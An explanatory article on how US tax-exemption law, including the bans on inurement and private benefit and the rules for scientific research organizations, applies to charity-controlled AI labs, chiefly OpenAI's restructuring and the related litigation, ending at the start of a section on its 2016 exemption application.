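# How US Tax-Exemption Law Constrains AI Labs Controlled by Charities

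## What tax exemption gives a charity and what it requires

A hybrid AI lab is an AI developer in which a tax-exempt charity controls, or once controlled, a company with private investors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is by far the largest. Charities that control big businesses are more common in Europe, where foundations with charitable missions control Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex (Eldar and Ørberg 2026, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*). US tax law restricts the arrangement, because a charity that wants to keep its federal exemption may not enrich the people who run it or serve private interests more than incidentally. The ban on enriching the people who run a charity dates from the Tariff Act of 1909, and Congress has barely changed its wording since.

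The exemption comes from section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, which covers organizations with charitable, scientific, educational, religious and a few similar purposes. People usually call all of them charities, although a museum or a laboratory can qualify without giving anything to the poor.

Tax-exempt status gives a charity two main advantages. First, the charity pays no federal income tax on what it earns from activities that further its purpose, while an ordinary corporation pays 21 percent of its profit. Income from a business unrelated to the purpose is still taxable. Second, donors may deduct their gifts. Someone who pays 30 percent on the last dollar of income and gives $100 to a charity saves $30 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $70 and the Treasury $30. The exemption does not cover a corporation that the charity owns, which files its own return and pays the ordinary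 corporate tax.

### The conditions

An organization must pass a test on its paperwork and another on its conduct, and failing either is enough to lose its tax exemption. Both tests come from a Treasury regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019).

The organizational test applies to an organization's founding documents, which must limit it to exempt purposes and must not expressly empower it to do much else. A charter that authorizes a manufacturing business fails, even if it also states that the organization exists for charity. An organization whose stated purposes are too broad also fails, even if everything it has ever done was charitable. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", for the benefit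 of the public, though whether that counts as charitable is a separate question.

The same test requires a dissolution clause, because a charity's assets must stay permanently dedicated to exempt purposes. If the charity closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to an exempt purpose or to a government for public use, never to members or shareholders. The IRS's *Organizational test* adds that if the documents name a specific recipient, they must also require it to be a 501(c)(3) organization when it receives the assets. State law can sometimes dedicate the assets if the documents don't, but an application for exemption moves faster if they include the clause.

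The operational test concerns what the organization does. The statute requires a charity to operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes, but the Treasury interprets that word loosely. A charity passes if it engages primarily in activities that accomplish its exempt purpose, and fails if more than an insubstantial part of its activity does not. No fixed percentage defines "insubstantial". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), whether an activity is insubstantial depends on the facts of each case, including the size of the non-exempt activity relative to the charitable activity.

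Neither test forbids profit, though a lot of commentary on OpenAI, including some of Elon Musk's, gets this wrong. The tax scholar Darryll Jones points out that Harvard could not be exempt if astronomical surpluses were incompatible with charity. As Jones (2025) explains in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, a charity may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Henry Hansmann, a scholar of nonprofit law and economics, named this rule the nondistribution constraint in 1980. Eldar and Ørberg describe it as a commitment device: donors and the public can trust the managers with the money because the managers cannot legally keep it.

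A company with shareholders exists largely to distribute profits to them. In a hybrid lab, a charity that may not distribute profits controls a company that has promised them to investors. Nearly all the legal difficulties arise from combining the two.

### Inurement and private benefit

Two prohibitions police the line, and people often mix them up.

Private inurement happens when a charity's earnings or assets go to an insider other than as fair payment for work or property. An insider is a person with enough influence over the charity to steer its money. The statute forbids private inurement in any amount.

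Private benefit is a benefit to anyone outside the class of people the charity exists to serve, whether or not that person is an insider. The IRS allows it if it is incidental to the charitable purpose in both kind and amount.

An example in the IRS regulation shows the difference between inurement and private benefit. A museum exhibits the work of promising unknown artists and offers all of it for sale. The artists get 90 percent of each sale, and the museum keeps the rest to cover its costs. The trustees have no connection with the artists, so no insider profits and there is no inurement on these facts. The museum still doesn't qualify for exemption, because its main activity sends most of the proceeds to a handful of private individuals, and a benefit of that size is not incidental to promoting the arts.

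In a second example, an educational charity teaches a program that belongs to a company owned by the charity's president. The charity pays royalties, the company sets the tuition, and any new course materials revert to the company when the license ends. This charity fails too, "regardless of whether the royalty payments" are reasonable. So a fair price normally answers a charge of inurement, but it may not answer a charge of private benefit if the charity's whole operation centers on someone's business.

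Whether someone counts as an insider depends on their real influence over the charity, not their title. The IRS's *Disqualifying and Non-Exempt Activities, Inurement and Private Benefit* (2025), a technical guide without legal force, lists founders, directors, contributors and key employees as possible insiders and cites a federal appeals court's view that "the reality of control" decides. Sam Altman, who is OpenAI's chief executive and sits on the charity's board, is clearly an insider. A passive investor is probably an outsider, so only the looser private benefit rule would apply. An investor that could dictate terms to the charity would be harder to classify.

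The ban on inurement is a little less strict in practice than its text suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have generally applied it strictly, but the IRS has in some situations found no inurement, with reasoning similar to what it applies to incidental private benefit.

### What the IRS decides and what the states decide

The IRS decides whether an organization gets and keeps its tax exemption. It can also impose penalty taxes on insiders who take too much from the organization, either instead of revoking the exemption or in addition to revoking it.

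State attorneys general oversee a charity's assets and purposes under state law, which overlaps with federal tax law but can restrict the use of those assets more narrowly. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) that federal tax law requires only that a dissolving charity's assets pass to another 501(c)(3) organization or to a government. Delaware's courts, however, treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. If OpenAI's charity closed and left everything to a children's hospital, it would satisfy the federal dissolution rule, but a Delaware official could still object that the money was meant for AI that benefits the public.

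In OpenAI's case, the visible regulators have been the attorneys general of Delaware, where it incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. OpenAI's announcements about its 2025 restructuring mention both offices but not the IRS. That is weak evidence about what the IRS did, because federal law keeps the agency's dealings with particular taxpayers confidential.

### OpenAI, 2015 to 2026

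OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its founders together pledged $1 billion and announced that they would do research without needing to generate a financial return. In 2016 the IRS recognized it as a tax-exempt charity, based on an application that made specific promises about the research.

OpenAI ran short of money, which Jones attributes to its own success. Once its research had shown how much profit AI might bring, people who could have donated invested in for-profit competitors instead, while each advance cost more than the last. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, the capped-profit company, which limited the returns of investors and employees. Early investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft became the main backer. Jones describes its $13 billion as part of a single deal in 2019, but that figure is closer to a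 running total. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* puts Microsoft's investment at more than $13 billion since 2019.

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a day-by-day account of Altman's firing and return a year later. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the next day there were reports that the board, under pressure from investors and staff, wanted him back. On November 20 Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive on November 22 under a new board, at first without a seat on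 it. Aprill and her coauthors observe that the letter would have been more persuasive if the employees who signed it had not stood to make money from a company then worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. Jones wrote before the plan changed and mistakenly treated the loss of control as complete. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Later that year, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's planned stake in the business at more than $100 billion.

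The recapitalization, which exchanged the old capped interests for ordinary shares, closed in October 2025. Taylor (2025), the board chair, announced it on October 28 in *Built to benefit everyone* and valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. One of the main disputes about the deal is whether that stake was fair value for what the charity gave up.

Two later events matter for the tax questions. OpenAI filed for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). At the start of December 2026, the New York Times reported that the charity's first tax filing since the restructuring showed holdings of about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That puts the charity ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*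 (2026) reproduces part of the Times report.

### The entities before and after

Before October 2025, OpenAI had four layers. The top layer was the charity, OpenAI, Inc. It wholly owned a small management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which the IRS treated as part of the charity rather than as a separate taxpayer. Below that was a holding entity owned by the charity, employees and investors. The fourth layer was the operating business, a capped-profit company owned mostly by the holding entity, with Microsoft holding a minority interest. The management company controlled both lower layers, so the charity's board had ultimate authority over all of them. The operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

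The structure that replaced it is much simpler. The charity is now the OpenAI Foundation. The business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at closing:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent, plus a warrant |
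| Microsoft | roughly 27 percent |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47 percent |

Everyone holds the same kind of stock, with no cap on returns. The warrant gives its holder the right to more shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special rights to appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. Its 26 percent stake alone would not let it outvote the other shareholders. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a critic's commentary, points out that the Foundation could sell that whole stake and still choose the board, because the power comes from its Class N share. The two boards are nearly the same in practice, since seven of the eight Foundation directors at closing also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico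 Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and OpenAI committed to having a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.

Eldar and Ørberg think the restructuring changed more than OpenAI's formal structure. They distinguish businesses that a nonprofit controls to raise money for good works from businesses that it controls so that the business itself will pursue the mission. OpenAI used to be a clear example of the second kind. They write that the restructuring appears to shift it toward the first, with the Foundation spending its wealth on disease research and on making society resilient to AI. OpenAI's position is that the Foundation and the company share one mission and that control has not moved. The Foundation's appointment rights support OpenAI's claim about formal control, but they don't show how the Foundation will use that control, which may matter more for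 tax purposes.

### Which other labs the rules reach

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, is directly subject to the 501(c)(3) rules. It raises few of the problems that OpenAI does because it has no shareholders expecting a return.

Mozilla is a closer parallel to OpenAI, whose lawyers cite it as a precedent. The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, owns the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company that makes the Firefox browser. But the foundation owns the whole corporation, so the profits belong to the charity, whereas others own almost three quarters of OpenAI Group.

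Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, falls outside these rules. It is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI Group, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to elect directors to its board, plays a role somewhat similar to the OpenAI Foundation's. But the trust is not a 501(c)(3) parent, so the IRS has no exemption to revoke, and neither the ban on inurement nor the limit on private benefit applies to what Anthropic pays its founders and investors. Anthropic's duties come instead from corporate law and the trust's terms.

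## Four views of whether tax law restrains these labs

OpenAI is the one large lab in which a charity shares ownership with private investors, so nearly all the debate about these rules is about OpenAI. The company and its experts say the structure is lawful and fairly ordinary. A coalition of nonprofits told California's attorney general that OpenAI broke federal tax law. Some critics think OpenAI may well have complied, which to them shows that the law requires little or is rarely enforced. People who compare the US with Europe worry that American law makes it too hard for a charity to keep control of a large business. These views overlap, since someone can think the structure is lawful and still think the law should prohibit it.

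### The structure is lawful and ordinary

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered the coalition and set out OpenAI's defense. The company's lawyers wrote the letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on May 15, ten days after the company had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Defenders first argue that the charity set up the capped-profit company, which let investors and employees share the profits, because it lacked the money to pursue its purpose otherwise. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. For-profit rivals were spending billions, and a charity could not match their pay.

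Most of the legal argument rests on that claim of necessity. A hospital that borrows to build a new wing enriches its bank, and nobody concludes that it has stopped being a charity. If OpenAI needed the capital and paid a market price for it, the investors' returns look much like the bank's interest. So OpenAI argues that private benefits to employees and investors are not inurement and do not mean that anyone has put the charity's assets to private use.

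The lawyers also say that OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit, that it might never make a profit, and that it could reinvest all its cash in research. When the nonprofit moved assets into the capped-profit company in 2019, it received a capped stake in addition to its right to whatever remained after everyone else reached their caps. An independent valuation commissioned by the board found that the stake matched the assets' market value. Microsoft negotiated at arm's length and never had a vote on the nonprofit's board, though it held an observer seat until July 2024. These are an interested party's assertions, and the letter gives no figures from the valuation.

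The lawyers cite Mozilla, which has worked with Google and Yahoo, as a precedent. The comparison is weak because Mozilla's for-profit company has no outside owners. Mozilla also had a dispute with the IRS over its search income, so it is not an example of a structure that the agency left alone.

Better evidence came from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, filed in August 2024. OpenAI called Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who teaches at New York University, to testify about charities with for-profit subsidiaries. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports his testimony that 92 percent of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He said it was not unusual for a subsidiary to be larger than its parent, and gave the example of the trust that runs a Pennsylvania school for underprivileged children and controls the $30 billion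 Hershey candy company. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has.

Hershey is in one respect a closer match to OpenAI than Mozilla is, because it is a listed company and the public owns shares alongside the trust. But nobody claims that making chocolate is charitable. The trust spends its Hershey dividends on the school, whereas OpenAI claims that developing AI is itself the charitable work. Hershey therefore belongs with the businesses that Eldar and Ørberg describe as raising money for good works. OpenAI's defense depends on it belonging to the other group, businesses whose work is itself charitable.

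The 92 percent figure has a similar limitation because it counts subsidiaries of every kind. It would presumably include a university that owns a small company to run its conference hotel. The report of Hemel's testimony does not give the number of subsidiaries with outside investors or the share of profit those investors take. Hemel's count makes it very hard to argue that owning a company is suspicious in itself, but it is much less informative about a charity that owns only 26 percent of one.

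OpenAI also presented a forensic accountant, Louis Dudney, who traced Musk's donations and testified that all of them had gone toward the nonprofit's mission. His testimony would answer a charge that someone pocketed the gifts, but OpenAI's critics mostly object that the gifts paid for research from which other people now profit.

### The rules were broken

The coalition OpenAI was answering included California and national nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders. It sent its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to Bonta on April 9, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. The coalition wanted him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer those assets to independent nonprofits. Regulators had done something similar in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers converted into companies. Most of the petition concerns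 California charity law, and the federal tax argument takes up only a few pages.

The petitioners call the 2019 structure "technically acceptable" because it left the nonprofit's board in clear control of the new company, and they quote Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz's description of it as "painstakingly structured" to protect the exemption. They object to what happened afterward, and above all to who would get the money.

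By their account, Microsoft's $10 billion investment entitled it to as much as 75 percent of the profits until it had recovered its money. The nonprofit would get nothing during that period, because the other investors had claims on the rest. After that, Microsoft would get 49 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent, until Microsoft reached a cap of $92 billion. On those terms, the nonprofit would have received between $3 billion and $4 billion by the time Microsoft reached its cap.

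These numbers are uncertain because the petitioners took them from financial journalism and commentary, not from the contracts. In its reply, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed them, but it did mention the nonprofit's capped stake, which the petitioners leave out and which might have paid the charity something earlier. The October 2025 recapitalization replaced the whole arrangement with ordinary shares. Still, if the split was roughly as the petitioners describe it, for years almost all of the profit was to go to parties other than the charity.

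To show that this breaks the law, the petitioners rely on cases in which courts looked past the paperwork:

- In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a single substantial non-exempt purpose destroys the exemption, however many good purposes accompany it.
- In *Harding Hospital v. United States* (1974), a nonprofit hospital had given a group of physicians control over its patients and the income from them, along with reduced rent. A federal appeals court found that the physicians were reaping commercial benefits from the hospital.
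- In *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner* (1979), the Tax Court dealt with a nonprofit entangled with a group of for-profit corporations. The court decided that the corporations were the ultimate beneficiaries and that the nonprofit was an instrument for subsidizing them.

The petitioners consider OpenAI an example of the last of these. They argue that tax-deductible donations and tax exemption in its early years gave the lab a head start on its competitors, and that investors are now collecting the proceeds. They add that other startups may copy this, starting as charities to grow faster and becoming commercial once their research is profitable.

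The petitioners argue that investors gained control as well as money. In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999), the Tax Court warned that a charity may be putting its property to private use when private interests control that property, even indirectly, and gain more than incidental benefits from it. As evidence of such control, the petitioners cite the events of November 2023, when the board fired Altman and people with a financial interest in the company got the decision reversed.

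The petitioners also object that OpenAI removed a commitment in its original certificate of incorporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". They concede that there are real worries about open-source AI, but they think OpenAI's motive was profit and call the change evidence of inurement. This is a weak tax argument, because federal law lets a charity exchange one exempt purpose for another.

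The petition's main legal weakness is its use of the word "inurement" for Microsoft's profits. To support that charge, the petitioners would have to show that Microsoft had enough influence over the charity to count as an insider. Otherwise, the charge is one of private benefit. OpenAI takes advantage of this confusion by replying, correctly, that a benefit to investors isn't automatically inurement. But its only response to the charge of excessive private benefit is that such arrangements are normal. Neither side proposes a way to decide when private benefit is excessive.

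The petitioners also took a question of federal tax law to a state official. OpenAI's lawyers noted that Bonta's office had said the nonprofit's tax status was a matter for the IRS when it recently turned down Musk's request to sue in the state's name.

### What the jury heard about nonprofit custom

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert witness. He charged $1,500 an hour and had never testified as an expert before. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, he testified about how nonprofits customarily behave, especially those with for-profit subsidiaries. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume certain facts about OpenAI and say what would follow from them.

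On those assumptions, Schizer said, OpenAI had departed from customary practice in several important ways. One assumption was that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to the mission. He said a board also could not accept a chief executive who failed to give it complete and reliable information.

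Schizer's most relevant testimony for tax purposes concerned Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which improved its claim on OpenAI's future revenue, and the 2025 recapitalization, which changed Microsoft's stake again. He testified that both times the nonprofit gave up significant value without adequately evaluating what it received in return, and he questioned whether the deals were fair to it. On cross-examination, a Microsoft lawyer put the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more if the board had done its job.

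That answers the lawyer's question well, because a charity that sells a $300 billion asset for $200 billion has lost $100 billion, however rich it remains. But Schizer needed a reason to think the asset was worth more than the nonprofit got. John Coates of Harvard Law School, testifying for OpenAI, attacked him on this point. Wang reports that Coates called Schizer's opinions repeatedly wrong and, in some cases, completely unsupported by quantitative analysis.

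Schizer does not appear to have given an opinion on tax law. Piedmont Exedra describes his testimony in some detail but does not mention the exemption, inurement or private benefit. OpenAI's experts had a similar brief. *Musk v. Altman*, on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists the topics that the parties proposed before trial, and Hemel's was how nonprofits customarily deal with the for-profit sector, including through affiliates and licensing. How common a practice is does not determine whether it complies with the exemption rules.

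The judge narrowed the evidence further in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She barred Schizer from discussing Microsoft's conduct, which Musk conceded was outside Schizer's expert report. She also kept the jury from hearing that neither attorney general had objected to the recapitalization. Witnesses could mention that OpenAI had negotiated with the two offices, but not what the offices decided.

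In May 2026, an accounting lecturer at the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) called inurement and private benefit central to Musk's claim. These two doctrines describe his grievance well, but he did not sue over them. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that he had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed them, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict settled no tax question, because neither claim depended on the conditions for federal exemption and the finding that they came too late did not decide whether Musk's accusations were true.

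### The rules permit too much, or go unenforced

Darryll Jones thinks tax law puts practically no limit on how much profit a venture like OpenAI could distribute. The ban on distributing profits applies to the charity but not to a company it controls, which may pay dividends to its shareholders like any other company.

The remaining rule allows only "incidental" private benefit, but no statute or regulation defines "incidental" as a percentage or a dollar amount. The usual approach is to compare the private gain with the good the activity does for the public, which favors charities whose missions promise very large benefits. Suppose a lab claims that its work will be worth $10 trillion to humanity. A $92 billion return to one investor would then be less than 1 percent of the public benefit and would look incidental, though a charity that ran a clinic could never justify such a sum.

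The museum in the Treasury's regulation seems to be a counterexample to Jones's conclusion. It failed to qualify for exemption because 90 percent of each sale went to the artists, and on the petitioners' figures OpenAI's investors and employees were at times to get 98 percent or more of the profit. But the museum could point to no large public benefit to set against the artists' share, whereas OpenAI would say that it can. A court might compare shares of the profit, or it might compare the profit with the public benefit. Jones's conclusion is much more plausible if courts do the latter.

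If Jones is right, OpenAI is in a strong legal position and the exemption benefits the public less than it appears to. Donors who assume that a charity's control limits profits would be mistaken.

One complaint is that the rules are poorly enforced, however strict they are. Private citizens generally cannot sue to have someone else's exemption withdrawn, and California's attorney general left the tax question to the IRS. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained to the IRS, but the agency has limited staff for such work and may not disclose what it does with a complaint. OpenAI is probably the most closely watched charity in the country. Two attorneys general have reviewed its structure and a jury has heard weeks of testimony about it, yet no court or agency has publicly decided whether it meets the conditions of its exemption.

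That is compatible with a clean bill of health. It is also compatible with an audit in progress, or with nobody having looked.

### US law makes nonprofit control hard to keep

The petitioners want stricter limits on what charities do with companies. People who admire the European foundations that control Novo Nordisk or Carlsberg take nearly the opposite view. They think a charity that holds a company permanently, and can't sell it to the highest bidder, can keep the company to its purpose for generations. Section 4943 of the US tax code discourages this by generally limiting a private foundation to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, less whatever its disqualified persons hold. If an American founder leaves a controlling stake to a private foundation, the foundation will usually have to sell most of the shares.

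Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg's work only partly supports this view. They value nonprofit control as a commitment device, but they attribute the commitment to the ban on distributing profits, which is the central rule of US charity law. The objection can therefore only be to the limits on ownership. Their comparison with Europe doesn't by itself show that those limits caused the difference, since inheritance taxes and family traditions also vary between countries.

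It is also hard to blame the ownership limits for OpenAI's restructuring, because they apply to private foundations and OpenAI describes its nonprofit as a public charity. OpenAI attributed the restructuring to pressure from investors. It said that many potential investors declined to join its recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary equity, and that those who did invest made their money conditional on a change of structure. Repealing the ownership limits in section 4943 would not have changed that. The trust set up by Hershey's founder has controlled the company for more than a century, which shows that a US charity can keep control of a big company if it has the right tax status and doesn't need tens of billions of dollars from outsiders.

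The worry is stronger for future labs. A founder who wanted to put a new AI lab permanently under a charity's control would have to find a way around section 4943 or make sure the charity qualified and remained qualified as a public charity.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about facts that the parties have not published, such as the terms of OpenAI's contracts with its investors. The rest is about what the law means. The main points in dispute are these:

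1. Is developing and selling AI a charitable activity? OpenAI's argument from necessity assumes that it is. If it isn't, then the capital was necessary for something other than the charity's exempt purpose, and the comparison with a hospital's loan fails.
2. Does the charity really control the company? OpenAI points to its legal powers, and Hemel testified that they are greater than most charities have. The petitioners point to the one occasion when the board tried to use such powers against the chief executive.
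3. When is an investor's return incidental? A court could look at the investor's share of the profit, at the size of the public benefit, or at whether the charity paid a market price for its capital. OpenAI could pass on one of these measures and fail on another.
4. Who is an insider, and has any insider received more than he or she gave? This matters most for Altman and the other executives. It also matters for Microsoft, whose gains the petitioners can call inurement only if it had real influence over the charity.
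5. Does the charity owe tax on money that it earns from the business? Even a charity that keeps its exemption can owe this.
6. Is OpenAI's parent a public charity or a private foundation? OpenAI says the former. If it ever became the latter, its 26 percent stake could put it in breach of the ownership limits.
7. Did the charity receive fair value in 2019, 2023 and 2025? The sides disagree even about what the charity owned. OpenAI says that its assets are mainly its equity in the company. The petitioners count the staff, the technology and the power to direct them as well, and a valuation that left those out would come in too low.
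8. Will anyone check? The charity's annual returns are public, but only the IRS can act on them, and a penalty has to be large enough to matter to an organization with $167 billion.

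## Whether building AI counts as charitable scientific research

OpenAI's defense of its investors' profits works only if developing AI is charitable. The usual argument that it is charitable is that it is scientific research. OpenAI called itself a "scientific research organization" in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's attorney general. The Treasury has detailed rules for such organizations, and a lab that keeps its best models secret has trouble meeting one of them.

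### The research regulation

The rules are in section 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5), in the same IRS regulation as the organizational and operational tests. The work must first be research that furthers a scientific purpose. The Treasury never defined "scientific", but both basic and applied research count. Training a large model to find out whether more data improves it is an experiment by any ordinary standard, so an AI lab should meet this requirement easily.

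The regulation then excludes work "of a type ordinarily carried on as an incident to commercial or industrial operations", such as routine product testing and the design or construction of equipment. Without this exclusion, a manufacturer could move its quality control department into a charity and deduct the donations that fund it. Publishing the results doesn't necessarily make the work charitable. The IRS's *Audit Technique Guide* cites a 1968 ruling about an organization that ran clinical tests of drugs. The test results appeared in medical journals, but the IRS concluded that the testing mainly benefited the drug manufacturers.

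Research must also be in the public interest, and any one of these is enough:

- The organization makes the results, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulae, available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis.
- It does the research for the federal government, a state or a local government.
- It directs the research toward benefiting the public. The regulation gives four examples: helping to educate university students, obtaining information that is then published, looking for a cure for a disease, and helping a region attract or keep an industry.

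So public availability is only one of several ways to meet this condition, and a charity looking for a cancer cure could meet it without publishing anything. The four examples are not exhaustive, so an AI lab could propose a fifth, such as making advanced AI safe.

A later paragraph removes much of that freedom. An organization does not qualify as scientific if it keeps ownership or control, "directly or indirectly", of more than an insubstantial portion of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research and does not make them available to the public. This applies whichever route the organization used. In practice, a lab that keeps its results has little choice but to make them available to the public, though it can decide not to if it hands them to a sponsor.

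A lab may give a single company exclusive rights only if there is no other practicable way to get the invention used for the public's benefit. A drug that nobody would pay to develop without exclusivity might qualify. Even then, the research must be for a government or directed toward benefiting the public.

How the regulation applies to AI is unclear. Training methods are plausibly "processes", and training code is under copyright, but a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are harder to classify under a rule that took effect in 1961. The regulation requires availability without discrimination but doesn't mention price, so a lab that licensed its training methods to anyone on equal terms would have a decent argument that it complies. Selling access to a chatbot is different, because the customer gets what the process produces and never sees the process.

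### What a lab must publish, and when

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) is the main guidance on publication. It concerns a research charity that works under contract for companies, which pay for the projects and own the resulting patents. The IRS accepted this arrangement as long as publication was "adequate and timely".

An adequate publication must disclose substantially all the information about the results that would be useful to the interested public. A patent alone is not enough. A timely publication must come as soon after the research ends as is reasonably possible without endangering the patent. The charity may therefore wait while the sponsor files its patent application with reasonable diligence.

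The IRS held that two kinds of project were not research in the public interest because they withheld or delayed publication for business reasons. In the first, the charity agreed to publish nothing because the sponsor wanted to keep a process secret. In the second, the sponsor put off its patent application to control when competitors learned of the work.

The ruling treated the secret projects as an unrelated business, whose income is generally taxable, but let the charity keep its exemption. The charity had taken on such projects only occasionally, though, and one that did mostly secret work would be in much more danger of losing its exemption. The IRS's *Intellectual Property*, an old training text, discusses a university research institute whose commercial projects rely on a partner's trade secrets. If such projects took up a substantial portion of the institute's money, time and effort,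 the IRS could argue that the institute had a substantial commercial purpose. The text suggests that the institute could avoid this by moving the commercial work into a for-profit subsidiary.

OpenAI did roughly that in 2019. The main difference is that OpenAI's subsidiary had outside investors, while the one in the actual case the IRS text goes on to describe was wholly owned.

Courts have treated contract laboratories more favorably than the IRS has. Quimbee's *IIT Research Institute v. United States* describes a dispute over a nonprofit that did research for government and industry. The IRS reviewed 58 of the institute's contracts and challenged 24 as unrelated to its scientific purpose, although they were no less sophisticated than the other 34. The IRS also argued that 13 contracts were not in the public interest. Some sponsors could withhold proprietary information for short periods,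 but the institute published or presented substantially all of its findings. The Claims Court ruled for the institute in 1985.

Two years earlier, in *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (1983), a federal district court had found most of another institute's privately sponsored projects free of tax because they helped to develop industry in the Midwest. OpenAI could try to argue that its work does the same for San Francisco. But both cases were about tax on particular income, not the institutes' exemptions, and neither institute was keeping a large stock of secrets for its own use.

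### Research or a product

The Tax Court was stricter about commercialization in *Washington Research Foundation v. Commissioner* (1985). The foundation wanted to patent and license inventions made at universities and research institutes in Washington state. The court agreed with the IRS that this was too much like an ordinary licensing business to be exempt. Congress granted relief the next year in the Tax Reform Act of 1986, so the case is weak authority today, but it shows that a court might not treat bringing research to market as research.

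The IRS has applied similar reasoning to software. According to Taxgirl, a tax blog, the agency used an internal watch list in 2010 to instruct staff to refer applications involving "open source software" to their managers, because there was no specific guidance. One such application came from the Yorba Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit that wrote free photo, audio and video software for the Linux operating system. Writing software made up 90 percent of its activity, and anyone could copy and modify the code.

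The IRS (2014) refused Yorba's application for tax exemption more than four years after receiving it, rejecting its claims to be charitable, educational and scientific. On science, the IRS found that Yorba was developing software "far beyond the point where research principles, if any, are established". It also found that Yorba's testing fixed bugs rather than validating hypotheses, and that releasing source code was like releasing a commercial product and was no substitute for publishing research results.

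The IRS also made a much weaker argument, that people could use Yorba's software for any purpose, including business and political campaigns. Anyone can use a published chemistry paper for any purpose too, and the research regulation favors that kind of openness. The EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that the IRS's objection conflicts with the freedoms that define free software. The Apache, GNOME and Mozilla foundations all held tax exemptions at the time, according to a post on dotat.at.

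The IRS has nonetheless kept using this argument. In May 2025 it denied tax exemption to an open-source group that a for-profit company maintained and funded, as Bloomberg Law reported in *IRS Denies Open-Source Software Company's Tax-Exempt Request* (2025). In another denial, reproduced in GiftLaw's *Tax-Exempt Status Denied for Software Organization* (2026), the IRS told a group that wrote patches for mobile apps that providing software "for anyone to use for any purpose" was a substantial non-exempt purpose. Such letters bind only the applicant, and nobody else may cite them as precedent, so they are evidence of how the IRS thinks, not of what a court would decide.

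Under the IRS's reasoning about Yorba, ChatGPT is a product. The experiments behind it look more like research than Yorba's photo organizer did, because they tested how well a much larger model would work, which nobody knew in advance. But the IRS would probably not accept a release of model weights as publication of those experiments, so a lab would need to publish papers explaining what it did and what it learned.

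### What OpenAI told the IRS in 2016

OpenAI applied for tax exemption on September 1, 2016, and received its exemption letter nine weeks later, on November 3. The Associated Press obtained the application from OpenAI in 2024, and ABC News published the AP's account as *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

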